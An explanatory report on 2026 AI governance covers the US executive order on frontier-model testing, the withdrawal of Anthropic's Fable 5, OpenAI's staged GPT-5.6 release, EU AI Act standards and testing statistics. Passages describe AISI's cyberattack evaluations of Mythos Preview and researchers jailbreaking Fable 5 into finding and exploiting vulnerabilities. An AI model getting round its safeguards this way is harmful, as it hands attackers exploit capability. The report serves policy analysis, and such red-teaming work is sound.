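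### From Mythos Preview to an executive order

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave it only to a limited group. Anthropic also began a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes.

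AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* offered an independent check on the company's claims. On expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

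The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, built around industrial control systems. But its scores were still rising when it reached AISI's limit on computing power, so the tests probably understated what a well-funded attacker could do with the model.

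GPT-5.5 soon performed about as well as Anthropic's model on a range of cyber tests, and OpenAI released it broadly. Sceptics cited this as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. The two companies had similar government test results but made opposite decisions about release, which the voluntary arrangement allowed.

Mythos alarmed officials in Washington. On its first day in office, the Trump administration had rescinded a Biden-era requirement for developers to give the government safety test results. After Mythos, its officials argued for weeks over how restrictive and mandatory a new testing programme should be, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported. One plan would have given the government access for 90 days. Cutting this to 30 was reportedly critical to winning over a sceptical industry, according to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation'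 in the Chokepoint State* (2026). A 90-day review would have taken up more than half the time between the releases of Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, and a 30-day review about a fifth.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its section on frontier models sets out four steps:

1. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model".
2. Agencies assess the model's cyber abilities with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides whether the model meets the threshold.
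3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are counted to the date trusted partners get access, although some news reports counted them to public release. If a developer hands over a model on 1 September, trusted partners could have it on 1 October, but the order sets no date for anyone else. Just Security points out that a developer and the government could agree to limit a model to trusted partners indefinitely.

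The threshold measures only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The order also sets no standard for safeguards and no consequence for a bad test result. It rules out a mandatory licence or preclearance under this section, and the president would have struggled to create one without an act of Congress.

Responsibility for the programme went mainly to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks. NIST, CAISI's parent body, has a consulting role. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* cites reports that some officials wanted national security work on AI to stay with the traditional security agencies. These agencies know more than CAISI about attackers and classified systems, but CAISI already had working relationships with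 the developers and had tested their models.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, a week after the order. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the company received a Commerce Department directive under export control law. The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

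Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later explained the background in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026): Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

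Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. On that evidence, the jailbreak added little risk beyond what existing tools already make possible. Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to every developer, releases of new frontier models would essentially stop.

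The administration said it feared that hostile users would bypass the safeguards. It had also tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to an official quoted by Axios and cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The official said the model should stay locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected, which might take a few weeks. This is a stronger argument than the Amazon report alone. Even if the first jailbreak unlocked only what weaker models could do, a later one might unlock the full abilities of Mythos 5, and the delay gave defenders time to prepare. Transformer still called the decision arbitrary because it wasn't based on a formal test or agreed threshold.

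Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, CAISI's opinion of the safeguards does not explain why the government withdrew the model.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic accepted continuing obligations that no statute required. Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. The department cited these promises in its letter and reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke them or circumstances changed (Cyber Security News, 2026).

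The dispute also led Anthropic to work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. Their draft scores a technique on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. If officials and developers had shared such a scale in June, they could at least have debated whether the Amazon technique was severe enough to justify a withdrawal. Scoring it would still have required judgement, and the companies writing the scale have an interest in where the threshold for action falls.

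### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

Before the Fable dispute had ended, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A person familiar with the discussions attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" ability.

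The preview began on 26 June. OpenAI sent the government the names of proposed customers and received feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). The flagship version, Sol, had not reached the most serious level of cyber risk under OpenAI's own standard. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and components of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this kind of government access process a long-term default, arguing that it kept the best tools from users, including people defending computer systems.

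CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light", and OpenAI announced the wider launch that night. A White House official rejected that description in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models.

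Two weeks before its request to OpenAI, the government had ordered a competitor to restrict its models after failing to get a voluntary pause. OpenAI could reasonably expect that refusing would have consequences, whatever officials said about its freedom to decide.

The table counts the days from each restriction to the return or start of wider access.

| Model | Restriction | Wider access | Delay |
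|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 12 June: withdrawn from all users | 1 July: public access restored | 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | 12 June: withdrawn from all users | 26 June: more than 100 US companies and agencies | 14 days |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June: approved partners only | 9 July: public release | 13 days |

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview voluntarily, so it does not appear. For Mythos 5, the 14 days apply only to the first organisations to regain access. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes them as a select group, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its other partners, including those abroad.

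The figure for GPT-5.6 may overstate the government's effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch on 26 June, but it also intended to keep testing during the preview, and some of that work might have delayed some features or led to changes anyway. The harm from the Fable withdrawal, by contrast, went beyond 19 days of lost use, because customers had already started to rely on the model and lost it without warning.

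All three waits were shorter than 30 days, a small part of the four-to-seven-month lead that closed models had over freely downloadable ones on AISI's cyber tests. Even so, a two-week delay may still matter a great deal to companies racing to release new models.

### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they finished it on the 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later but would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House showed the framework to selected companies. More than 25 organisations from the left and right then wrote asking for it to be published, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). CBS News found it still unpublished on 10 September. In early November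 The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

Some secrecy is justified, because a public benchmark for cyberattacks could give attackers ideas, and a developer could train a model to score just below a known threshold. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish who decides, how long a review can last, what counts as a sufficient safeguard and how a company can challenge a decision. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that even the administration did not know which standards a company would have to meet before officials accepted the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. Outsiders cannot tell whether the framework has since specified those standards.

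In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu raises the separate problem that the NSA's director has authority both to set the threshold and to decide which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres as outside assessors and having NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The extra step would add time, though Liu thinks the centres' existing contracts and secure facilities would keep it manageable.

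There are good reasons to expect the arrangement to favor large developers even though it restricts them, but it is too early to measure any advantage. The order directs agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other outside group. Anthropic had worked with the government on the approach for weeks before the order, and OpenAI published its own proposals on the day Trump signed it. Smaller companies and those that publish their models for download were mostly absent when the White House previewed the result. A company that releases a model for download cannot easily give trusted partners early access, because any partner could pass on a copy. The order also contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a company's connections may affect whether it gets early access.

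The most serious objection concerns political abuse. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes two hypothetical cases. In one, the government approves the Republican Party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejects its Democratic counterpart. In the other, it delays a company's model while a competitor linked to the president's family goes ahead. The organisation is strongly critical of the administration, but no published rule would prevent either case, and a company treated unfairly would have no set procedure for appeal.

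Anthropic's experience gives some support to the fear. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The government might have looked for a reason to withdraw Fable 5 in retaliation. But officials restricted OpenAI's next model within two weeks, although OpenAI had no comparable dispute with them, and they lifted the controls on Anthropic soon afterwards. These events fit a real security concern at least as well as retaliation. Without public reasons for the decisions, it is hard to rule out either.

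The administration defends the voluntary approach as a way to improve security without slowing the industry. Officials get an early look at dangerous abilities, and critical infrastructure companies can use a model to find their own weaknesses before attackers have it. The order also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, which makes a short delay more useful. An informal process can also adapt quickly. CAISI tested GPT-5.6 and OpenAI released it within two weeks, whereas a conventional rule might have taken years to write.

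This speed depends on companies taking part, however. The Congressional Research Service warns that the framework could leave gaps if major developers decline to join, if the definition of a covered model is narrow or if the review is too short. The government can threaten a reluctant company with export controls, as it showed in June, but then the framework is no longer meaningfully voluntary. To that extent, the critics' charge of "de facto licensing" is fair, even though the order creates no licence.

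In September 2026 the United States asked for its agencies to test new models before Britain's AISI does. If developers agree, AISI may have to test in the time left before launch or ask them to delay it. AISI relies on developers' goodwill for such requests, while the events of June have strengthened the American agencies' requests.

### The alternatives in Congress

Anthropic complied with the June directive but called for a legal process for the government to block unsafe releases, with clear rules based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress also accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but it wants Congress to make that power temporary and subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. They therefore disagree with the administration mostly about who can use the power and under what limits.

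Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, but none had become law. Transformer compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would move release decisions from an informal group of White House and security officials to a body with a statutory duty.

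| Proposal | Who would decide | Evidence and standards | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | New Commerce regulator | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | New Commerce regulator | Evaluations | Advanced models would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | New Commerce regulator | Evaluations, with government evaluators working inside companies | Most measures would start after 18 months |

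The MONITOR Act comes closest to the licensing system that the June order disclaims. A slow regulator keeps even safe models off the market if developers need its approval, but may let a dangerous model through if it can only block releases. A bill can reduce either problem by setting a deadline, but the testing institutes would then need enough staff and access to finish on time.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator would have evaluation results but no binding federal standard to measure them against. This would let the regulator respond to new risks, but it could revive the June argument over how severe a weakness must be before the government intervenes. A standard written into law would make decisions easier to predict and to challenge in court, but it would be harder to change when a new model made it obsolete.

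The SAFE AI Act would probably give officials the best evidence, because evaluators inside a company could follow a model throughout its development instead of starting when it was nearly finished. The draft, which has one Republican backer, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

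None of the proposals would override stronger state laws, so a large developer could have to undergo federal testing and also publish and follow a safety framework under California law.

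## How research becomes a technical standard with legal force

The European Union's AI Act is a binding law of the kind that Congress is still debating, but it leaves much of the technical detail to others. Private standards bodies write that detail for AI systems in sensitive settings such as hiring, and independent experts wrote it for general-purpose models. Safety researchers can therefore affect what the Act requires in practice without persuading legislators. The companies that the Act regulates can too, and they usually have more people available to take part.

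### The European route, step by step

Since 1985, EU legislators have regulated many products by setting "essential requirements", which state what a product must achieve, and leaving the engineering to standards bodies. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023) explains that this division is supposed to keep political decisions with EU institutions, which works when the law is precise. A law on watercraft, for example, sets maximum noise levels in decibels, so engineers only have to work out how to measure and reduce the noise. But the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which someone still has to define.

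This part of the Act covers high-risk systems, those that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. Examples include software that ranks job applicants and AI components that keep medical devices safe. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The two bodies had set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021.

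EN 18286 was the first of these standards to complete the process. It covers quality management systems, the written procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and monitors its AI.

| Step | What happens | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislators set a general requirement | Article 17 of the AI Act, 2024 |
| Request | The Commission asks for a standard on named requirements | May 2023, revised in 2025 |
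| Drafting | Committee experts agree on a text | Working Group 2 of JTC 21 |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies collect comments from anyone interested | Draft submitted 30 October 2025 |
| Vote and adoption | National bodies approve the final text | Adopted 12 July 2026 |
| Citation | The Commission reviews the standard and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal | 14 October 2026 |

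The process took almost three and a half years. The Commission made its first request before the Act was final because it knew the standards would take time.

Citation gives a standard legal force because authorities must then presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). According to European Commission guidance, the burden of proof moves to the public authority, which has to show that the system breaks the law. A company may satisfy the Act in some other way, but then it has to prove that it complies. Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so a standard may be the most detailed test that a system faces before it goes on sale.

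In its 2016 *James Elliott Construction* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, although private bodies write them. The court also expects the European Commission to monitor that work closely. Seven Commission officials advise JTC 21 as non-voting observers, according to the Commission's February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

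Researchers who discover a serious flaw in a standard after its citation cannot file a formal objection themselves and have to persuade a member state or the European Parliament to do so. The Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### From the Act's wording to a testable clause

Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, to set out in writing how and how often it will test the system before, during and after development. An auditor could not do much with that requirement alone, because a single page of procedures might satisfy it as well as a much more detailed set.

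CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes how JTC 21's draft turned the article into specific controls on governance, documents and evidence. The mandatory clauses use "shall", and an organisation has to meet them to claim that it follows the standard. An invented clause on testing might read: "For each test, the provider shall record the quantity measured, the data used, the result required to pass and the date of the next test." An auditor can ask for the record of the current version and check whether anything is missing.

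That check would show whether the company had set a pass mark, but not whether the pass mark was high enough. The same problem is worse for accuracy. For software that ranks job applicants, a committee could choose a measure, such as the share of qualified applicants the software rejects, and require tests on data that resemble the real applicants. It would struggle to set one maximum for every employer and job. How many wrongful rejections to tolerate is also a political question, which engineers have no special authority to answer.

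A committee can avoid setting a limit itself by requiring each company to choose one and justify it. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, acknowledged in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) that standards bodies tend to specify processes more than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, gave the example of a company that completes every required step for detecting and reducing bias but still sells a harmful system.

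The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, by contrast, calls for reproducible tests and clauses that leave no room for arbitrary choices. It also says that requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. A quality management standard fits that last criterion awkwardly, because Article 17 regulates how the company works. The first AI standard with legal force therefore mostly governs how a company organises its testing. Most of the measures and test methods that safety researchers develop would belong in the standards on accuracy, robustness and risk management, which are taking longer.

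### Who sits on the committee

A researcher normally joins JTC 21 through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. Each body has a "mirror committee" that follows the European work, agrees on national positions and appoints experts to the working groups. Researchers who do not join can still comment during the public enquiry. For EN 18286, DIN accepted comments until 20 April 2026.

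European groups can also take part directly. EU law reserves a role for organisations representing consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses, and the Commission helps fund them. The four organisations in this role all follow JTC 21, and the one for small businesses leads the working group that drafted EN 18286. None of them represents researchers. Groups without a reserved role, such as Algorithm Audit and the children's rights organisation 5Rights, also contribute.

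Most of the experts Galvagna interviewed thought civil society faced prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation, including the time required, the complexity of the process and the dominance of industry. National bodies may also charge membership fees. CEN and CENELEC do not allow working documents to circulate outside the bodies involved, so academic researchers cannot freely show drafts to colleagues who know more about a particular test. Academics also get little publishable work from months of meetings.

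In January 2023 the committee created a task group on inclusiveness at the suggestion of the trade union and small business organisations. The group meets monthly, publishes a newsletter and has surveyed the committee's membership. The EU has also paid more than €7 million to over 900 standards experts through the StandICT fellowship programme, though only some of them work on AI. This money makes participation cheaper but does not change the confidentiality rules.

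Outsiders do not know exactly who the committee's members are. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, searched LinkedIn and other public sources and identified 143 people who said they were involved. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, which together made up 55%. Another 23 came from academia and think tanks, and 13 came from civil society. The other 29 belonged to none of these groups.

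The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman instead cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The difference may depend largely on how the survey classified consultants. If the 24 consultants in the campaigners' sample counted as independents, and the 29 unclassified people also came from outside industry, the non-corporate share would be 62%. If the consultants did not count as independents, it would be at most 45%. Neither count is a full census. The campaigners could find only people who advertised their role, and the survey results are on a platform closed to the public. In January 2025, the Commission had told the campaigners that industry still made up the majority.

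The sample is better evidence that business has a strong presence on the committee than that a few American companies run it. More than half the corporate representatives worked for European companies, and nearly a quarter for American ones. But counting representatives can miss coordination between them. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several national delegations, and one anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. A company can also offer its internal policy as the starting point for a draft, which gives it influence before anyone votes.

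Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the minutes and experts' affiliations, and to make consultants disclose their clients. The Commission replied that drafts have no legal effect before citation, that releasing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests, and that its usual conflict-of-interest rules would exclude the AI companies whose expertise the committee needs. The last point is a good reason not to ban company employees, but the Commission could publish their affiliations without excluding anyone.

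On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) records her finding that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and has taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, but she encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparency. Her decision does not settle whether the public has a right to see the minutes. In an earlier letter she had noted that the Court of Justice has recognised a public interest in access to finished standards but has not ruled on documents from the drafting stage. A member of the public can therefore comment on a draft without being able to find out who proposed a clause or why the committee rejected an alternative.

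### Why the standards were late

The Commission's first request set a deadline of April 2025. A revised request that year moved the deadline to August 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to start. A presentation by the committee's secretariat, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), gave three main reasons for the delay: the standards were complex and the first of their kind, consensus among many interests took time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. The delay, which some critics complained about, was therefore partly a result of the wider participation that others wanted.

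CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets out emergency measures that the two organisations' governing boards adopted in October 2025. The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Each draft would then return to its working group for final comments before going to public enquiry. If the enquiry was positive, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version of the standard.

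Committee members disagreed heatedly about working methods, participation rules and governance, according to Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*. Smith, who chairs a consortium on AI quality, saw a tension between meeting the deadline and reaching broad agreement on sound standards. The emergency measures carry risks. Drawing a group from already active experts favours organisations that can pay people to take part. And if a researcher points out during the enquiry that a test measures the wrong thing, companies may gain a presumption of conformity from the flawed version while the committee prepares a better one. The Commission can prevent this by refusing to cite the standard, but that causes more delay.

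By late 2026 the results were modest. EN 18286 was in force as a harmonised standard, but CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), the companion standard on cybersecurity, was still a draft in July. Under the accelerated plan, the other main standards, including those on risk management and conformity assessment, were due in the last quarter of the year. The Commission must then review each one before citing it, which took about three months for EN 18286.

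### The postponement of the high-risk duties

The EU changed the law partly because the standards were missing. In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the high-risk duties only after it had confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected that mechanism and chose fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties would have begun.

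Stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, a delay of 16 months. AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys, has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

Supporters can argue that this is realistic and necessary. Without standards, a small company would have to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means and might redo the work once a standard appeared. National authorities would also lack an agreed benchmark and might reach different conclusions about the same product. The argument is weaker for large companies, which can afford their own legal and technical analysis and whose employees may already know what the drafts contain.

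On the other reading, the EU has weakened protection for people who had no part in the delay. Companies could have met the duties by other means, since the Act never made harmonised standards compulsory. Someone rejected for a job by a faulty system in early 2027 will lack protections that the original law promised for August 2026. The postponement can also exempt systems beyond the new date, and a longer delay allows more of them to qualify. A company that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before that date can keep selling the same type without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design.

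The EU could also have used "common specifications", technical rules that the Act lets the Commission write itself and that carry the same presumption of conformity. Karen Yeung, a law professor, argued in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* that the delay gave the Commission a chance to produce such rules through a more open process. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance. It would have faced the same hard technical questions as JTC 21 with less time to answer them, so common specifications might not have been ready by August either. But they could have covered a few of the best-understood requirements and let those duties start on time.

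Fixed dates give companies on the committee less to gain from slow progress than the Commission's original proposal, which tied the start of the duties to when the Commission declared the standards ready. However, legislators could postpone the duties again if the standards are still missing in 2027.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The EU used a faster method for general-purpose models. Independent experts began work on a Code of Practice in September 2024, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, a little over nine months later. The experts who chaired the working groups, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote successive drafts and took comments from companies, academics and civil society. They did not need national delegations to agree, and no national bodies voted on the text.

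Industry was still closely involved under this method. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages from early on". But the drafters' identities were public, unlike those of the people who write a harmonised standard.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which applies to models that pose systemic risk. The AI Act identifies these models partly by how much computation went into training them. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its duties under the Act, but only harmonised standards and common specifications can create a presumption of conformity.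 A company that refuses to sign has the same duties and must show by other means that it meets them.

The Code's rules on who manages risk inside a company show how an idea from research can become part of such a text. Banks and other businesses have long used a "three lines" model, in which managers who take risks must also manage them, a separate team advises and monitors those managers, and internal auditors check both and report to the board. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett proposed in a 2022 paper, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, that AI developers adopt the model, partly because it could expose gaps in a company's risk management.

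Commitment 8 of the Code divides responsibility in much the same way. Companies must assign "risk ownership", "risk support and monitoring" and "risk assurance", which correspond to the three lines, and "risk oversight", which corresponds to the board's role. Each company must describe the allocation in its safety framework and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis with a practical checklist published in October 2026, notes that the measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. An idea under discussion in AI research at the end of 2022 had therefore become a commitment for leading developers by the summer of 2025, although the drafters could have borrowed it directly from those industries rather than from Schuett's paper.

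The same commitment shows how much judgement the Code leaves to companies. An outsider can check whether a developer has appointed someone to provide assurance, but will find it harder to tell whether that person can safely give the chief executive bad news.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the 2026 amendment did not postpone them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model, and the Commission can restrict the model's sale in the EU or fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine requires a breach of the Act, so departing from the Code is not enough by itself. The amendment also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising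 many of the AI products that developers build on their own models.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has already used its new position to question OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. Researchers also take part in enforcement through a scientific panel of independent experts, which the Act created and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh now chairs. The panel can formally alert the AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk, so a research finding can reach the regulator without first becoming a standard or a clause in the Code.

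### Voluntary standards from NIST and ISO

Many organisations use voluntary AI standards. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023, groups the work of managing AI risk under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. It suggests what an organisation should consider but lets it decide how much risk to accept. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published the same year, sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation, and outside auditors can certify that a company meets them.

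CEN and CENELEC can adopt international standards as European ones, but the Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17 because its purpose and concept of risk differed too much from those of the AI Act. ISO's management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A recruitment company could manage its risk of lawsuits and lost customers well while its software kept rejecting good candidates unfairly. JTC 21 therefore had to write a new standard, which added to its workload.

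A customer can make ISO/IEC 42001 binding by requiring certification in a contract, and a government can do the same when it buys software. Legislators can also attach a legal benefit to a voluntary standard. Texas, for example, gives some protection from liability to a company that finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar recognised framework. California's SB 53 instead requires large frontier developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but lets them choose which standards.

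## How much testing it takes to show that a system is safe

A standard can require a company to test its system and record the results, but someone still has to decide how many tests are enough. A short statistical calculation can help them decide, for both cars and AI agents. It gives the lowest failure rate a developer can claim after a series of tests without a failure.

### The rule of three

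Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of the situations it meets. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a failure rate as ruled out if it would produce a clean series less than 5% of the time. The limit is therefore the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

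By the rule of three, a hundred tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than about 3% of the time, and a thousand show that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time. The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many uses. The probability that a particular system is safe also depends on what the testers knew before they started.

If a model fails to complete a simulated cyberattack in 100 attempts, its developer cannot rule out a success rate of 1 in 34 with 95% confidence, and an attacker may well be able to try 34 times. If the model succeeds once in n attempts, the upper bound on its success rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer needs almost 60% more tests to support the same claim.

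### What driverless cars have shown

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which is how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years.

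No real fleet can count on having no failures, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed when some occur. The table gives each distance at 95% confidence and the years the same fleet of 100 cars would take to drive it.

| What is counted | To show a rate no higher than the human one, if there are no failures | To measure the rate to within 20%, if it matches the human one | To show a rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower |
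|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

Driving the distances in the last column would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Smaller improvements need far more driving, because the distance depends on the inverse square of the gap between the two rates. Showing a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles. A fleet slightly safer than human drivers would save lives, but test driving could not prove it in any useful time. Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing test driving with simulations and pilot studies, and writing rules that could change as evidence came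 in.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list about system safety, a reliability researcher objected that nobody would develop a car without first taking many precautions. The researcher argued that these precautions give some confidence, and miles driven safely add to it, but agreed that strong claims are hard to prove and that confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

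Driverless taxis have since provided real data. Waymo, which operates them in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about 3, compared with about 58 for human drivers). It takes far fewer miles to demonstrate improvements this large than to demonstrate the 20% reduction in the table.

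Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. At the 2013 national rate, about three people would have died over that distance, so even with no deaths, the distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum.

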